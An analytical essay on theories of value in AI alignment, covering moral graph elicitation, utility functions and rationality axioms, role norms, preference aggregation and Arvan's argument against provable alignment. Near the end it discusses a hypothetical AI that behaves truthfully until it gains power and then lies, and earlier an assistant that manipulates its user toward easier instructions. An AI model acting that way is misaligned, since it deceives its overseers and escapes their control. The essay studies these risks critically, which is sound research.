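Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people started with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. The method records these considerations as values, defined as "criteria, used in choice,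 which are not merely instrumental". Participants then judge whether following one value instead of another would make a person wiser in that situation. These judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

The 89% figure measures whether people accept the method, which matters, but it doesn't show that the graph describes their values correctly. Edelman and colleagues criticise text-based methods because a system may suggest a value and then treat the user's agreement as evidence that they hold it. An interview conducted by a language model carries the same risk. The result also depends partly on how the method defines a value. A participant who thinks scripture settles the question might not accept that access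 to mentors is what they really care about.

Edelman and colleagues describe other, more speculative uses. An assistant asked about healthy living could find out whether the user wants vitality and joy or just better test results. A moderation system could recognise when members of a minority are reclaiming a slur, instead of banning them. An intermediary could negotiate with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pay it according to how much their lives improved. That last idea needs a proxy for improvement, which AI companies would have a financial reason to exploit.

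Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and list questions that would test it. They ask whether values elicited this way lead AI agents to act in ways that users endorse, whether language models apply these values reliably in different contexts, whether larger models do so better, and whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations. A direct test would train one learner on people's choices and another on their moral graph, then compare how well each predicts the verdicts those people reach on new dilemmas after reflection. Edelman and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

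### Can a richer function answer the critics?

A defender of utility functions can reply that a function's domain may include anything, even fairness and reasons. Suppose the lake cabin has one good bed, and Marta must give it to Ben or to Chloe. She cares about them equally, so each outcome is worth 1 to her. Tossing a coin has an expected utility of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1,$$

which is no better than simply handing the bed to Ben. But Marta would rather toss a coin, because it is fair. This seems to violate the independence axiom, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as either. The violation disappears if the outcomes include how she made the decision. If "Ben gets the bed after a fair toss" and "Chloe gets the bed after a fair toss" are each worth 1.2, tossing the coin is the best option. A function can encode rights in the same way, by giving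 low scores to histories in which somebody breaks a promise. If its inputs include carbon emissions, it can also tell Chloe from Ben.

A model also does not have to be a theory of what value is. The reward function fitted to Google Maps trips improved people's routes, and would have done so whether or not drivers have anything like it in their heads.

This reply works, but it leaves the model able to fit any behaviour and so unable to predict what someone will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If nothing limits the form of the utility function, one that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other explains the behaviour as well as a taste for fruit does. Some such function will also fit whatever the shopper buys next, just as some transitive ranking would have fitted any answers about a thousand pairs of holidays.

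Adding a single feature requires far fewer extra examples. Giving Marta's function a third weight, for the fairness of the procedure, raises its VC dimension from 2 to 3, so learning it takes roughly 50% more examples. The machine must also be able to recognise a fair procedure, which may take a much longer program than measuring quietness. The defence therefore holds as long as somebody decides which features to include and which differences to ignore. That decision requires a view about what people value, which can't be derived from the mathematics and which the critics say is missing.

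In learning theory terms, a thick model of value restricts the hypothesis class based on claims about what values are. The two sides therefore seem closer than their rhetoric suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that every representation of preferences faces this tension, and that utility functions are useful because engineers keep them compact.

### Must a rational agent have a utility function?

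Any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some function, so calling an agent a utility maximiser tells us little. The second of the four theses makes a stronger claim, that rationality requires an agent's preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Marta found the cabin and the room in Lisbon hard to compare, though she preferred the room with 20 euros off to the same room at full price. Suppose she has booked the discounted room and somebody offers her the cabin instead. She accepts, since she doesn't prefer the room. Then they offer her the full-price room in place of the cabin, and she accepts again. She now has her original room but has paid 20 euros more for it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used such an argument to defend completeness,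 and builds on it to argue for the other axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule suggested by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that a person should never accept an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Marta can swap the discounted room for the cabin, but must then refuse the full-price room. She loses nothing, and her preferences remain incomplete. But the rule makes her preferences harder to learn, because her choices depend on earlier offers. A learner that saw only the refusal would wrongly infer that she prefers the cabin to the full-price room.

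Even an agent that wanted to obey the axioms might be unable to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Modibo Camara's proof that, for a large class of utility functions, making choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function takes more computation than is feasible, so an agent with such a function has to approximate.

If rationality doesn't require a utility function, designers can try to build useful systems without one. An assistant that is rewarded for each instruction it carries out, and adds up those rewards over its lifetime, gains by persuading its user to give it easier instructions. To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences between outcomes that involve the same schedule of instructions, but no preferences between different schedules. It would then try to do each task well without caring which task came next. They acknowledge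 that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale. An assistant that doesn't care which instructions it gets might also influence them by accident.

### Norms for a role

Expected utility theory takes an agent's basic preferences as given and provides no test of which ones are acceptable. For this reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the third thesis, and argue that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role. For example, if Viktor asks a kiosk's ordering system for cigarettes, it should probably sell them to him, but an app he installed to help him quit smoking should not. His preferences are the same in both cases, so they can't account for the difference.

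According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, chatbot training already works partly this way. Developers usually ask annotators whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The answers are judgements about how well the reply meets a standard, although researchers call them preferences.

For general-purpose assistants, some critics propose the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't claim to know a person's values better than the person does. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without deciding which is best. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help them harm others.

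However, different roles can have conflicting norms. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their judgements would hide this difference, so the designers of a hospital system must decide which role it will fill. Some roles also have norms that few outsiders would endorse, so it might be bad to build a perfect assistant to a ruthless debt collector, for example.

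The proposal changes the target more than the method. A developer who trains a model on judgements of good assistance is still fitting a function to data, so the questions about sample size, systematic mistakes and overoptimisation still apply. Norms may be easier to learn, since they often forbid a few things instead of ranking everything, but this depends on the norm.

### Who gets to decide?

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if every person and the AI system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

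$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should get. He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who could turn out to be any member of the population would give each person the same weight. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, which is not true of real populations.

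Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even if preferences are added up correctly, the data may measure the wrong thing. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This is evidence that users would enjoy the chatbot, but not that developers should build it. It might be fairer to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most annotators miss a certain kind of antisemitic trope, a system trained on their majority view will fail to detect it too, so the judgments of the people most affected should perhaps count for more.

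Some critics propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards it must meet. Where negotiation is impractical, designers could use the standards those people would hypothetically agree to. A practical advantage is that people who disagree about what matters most can often agree on what nobody may do. But predicting a hypothetical agreement requires a model of the people involved, and somebody has to decide who is affected. Li adds that participation puts the burden of articulating values on communities, some of which have fewer resources for it than others.

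In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has mostly avoided such questions by borrowing a theory of value from economics. They started with four influential papers and looked at others that cited them between 2016 and 2024. Two annotators read each of the resulting 94 papers.

| What the annotators found | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
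|---|---|---|
| No definition or description of values | 79% | 75% |
| Values are measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| The method maximises utility | 87% | 84% |
| No statement of whose values | 91% | 80% |
| Thin description of values | 66% | 53% |
| Values are static | 53% | 51% |

The figures for preferences and utility are fairly solid, but the last two rows are too unreliable to support much. Even the first row is less reliable than it looks, because two annotators who each marked a random 79% of the papers "no definition" would agree 67% of the time. The choice of papers also favours the conclusion, since three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that maximising utility is built into that kind of training.

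Smart and colleagues argue that these methods assume values are individual, rational, unchanging and reducible to one thing. They point out that the assumptions remain in the method whether or not the engineer believes them, and that few of the papers defend them. This is a better criticism than their claim that anyone who uses the methods is committed to that view of values, which goes too far. An engineer can fit a reward model because it improves a chatbot, without believing any of the assumptions. Nor does a theory's origin in economics make it wrong.

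Their findings about human raters are more troubling. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many raters they used, and the number was usually below 100. One of the starting papers acknowledged that its method matched a model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Other papers replaced human raters with language models or simulated people, arguing that humans were slow, expensive or unreliable. Improving the function does not answer the objection that the wrong people, or no people, supplied the data.

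### Is reliable alignment impossible?

Suppose everyone agreed on the target and on who should choose it. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, would still call alignment a "fool's errand". The article summarises for readers of Scientific American a proof that Arvan, a philosopher, had published in the journal *AI & Society*. As summarised there, the argument needs four premises:

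1. A language model may face far more situations than anyone could test.
2. Any evidence about the model, including evidence about its inner workings, comes from a tiny fraction of those situations.
3. Infinitely many functions fit that evidence, and some of them are harmful in situations nobody has tested.
4. Evidence that fits both a safe function and a harmful one gives no reason to expect the safe one.

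Arvan illustrates the third premise with two functions. One is "tell humans the truth", and the other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. No test before that date could have distinguished them. The date has passed, but the example works equally well with a later one.

The first two premises are true, though the number of situations matters less than Arvan suggests. If a model would misbehave in more than 1% of the situations it will face, 299 tests drawn at random from those situations would expose the problem with 95% probability, no matter how many situations there are or how many functions the model could have learned. The third premise is also true, as illustrated earlier by the two functions that both fit Marta's ratings of quietness.

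The fourth premise is the weak one, because it would rule out learning anything from experience. "Bread is nourishing" and "bread is nourishing until next January, and then poisonous" both fit all the evidence so far, but people keep eating bread because they expect the simpler pattern to continue and know something about how bread nourishes them. Arvan recommends controlling AI systems as societies control people, through policing, military force and social incentives. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, so by the fourth premise it gives no reason to expect deterrence to work in future.

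A better version of the argument doesn't need the fourth premise. Unlike bread, which has no reason to wait until January, a system with harmful goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it had power. A single goal would explain both the good behaviour and the bad behaviour that followed, so a preference for simple explanations would not count strongly against this pattern. The 299 tests would not help either, because nobody can draw a random sample from Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, the situations in which an AI system really does have power over people.

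This version shows that good behaviour in tests cannot establish that a system would be safe with power. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible, since a system could be aligned without anybody being able to prove it, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. For example, somebody can read a ten-line program and see that it never checks the date, without running it on every date. Arvan replies that research on the inner workings of language models also covers only a fraction of the conditions they will face. That is a fair description of the research so far, but the obstacle is the size of the models and how little anyone understands them, and a proof about the number of possible functions doesn't address either problem.
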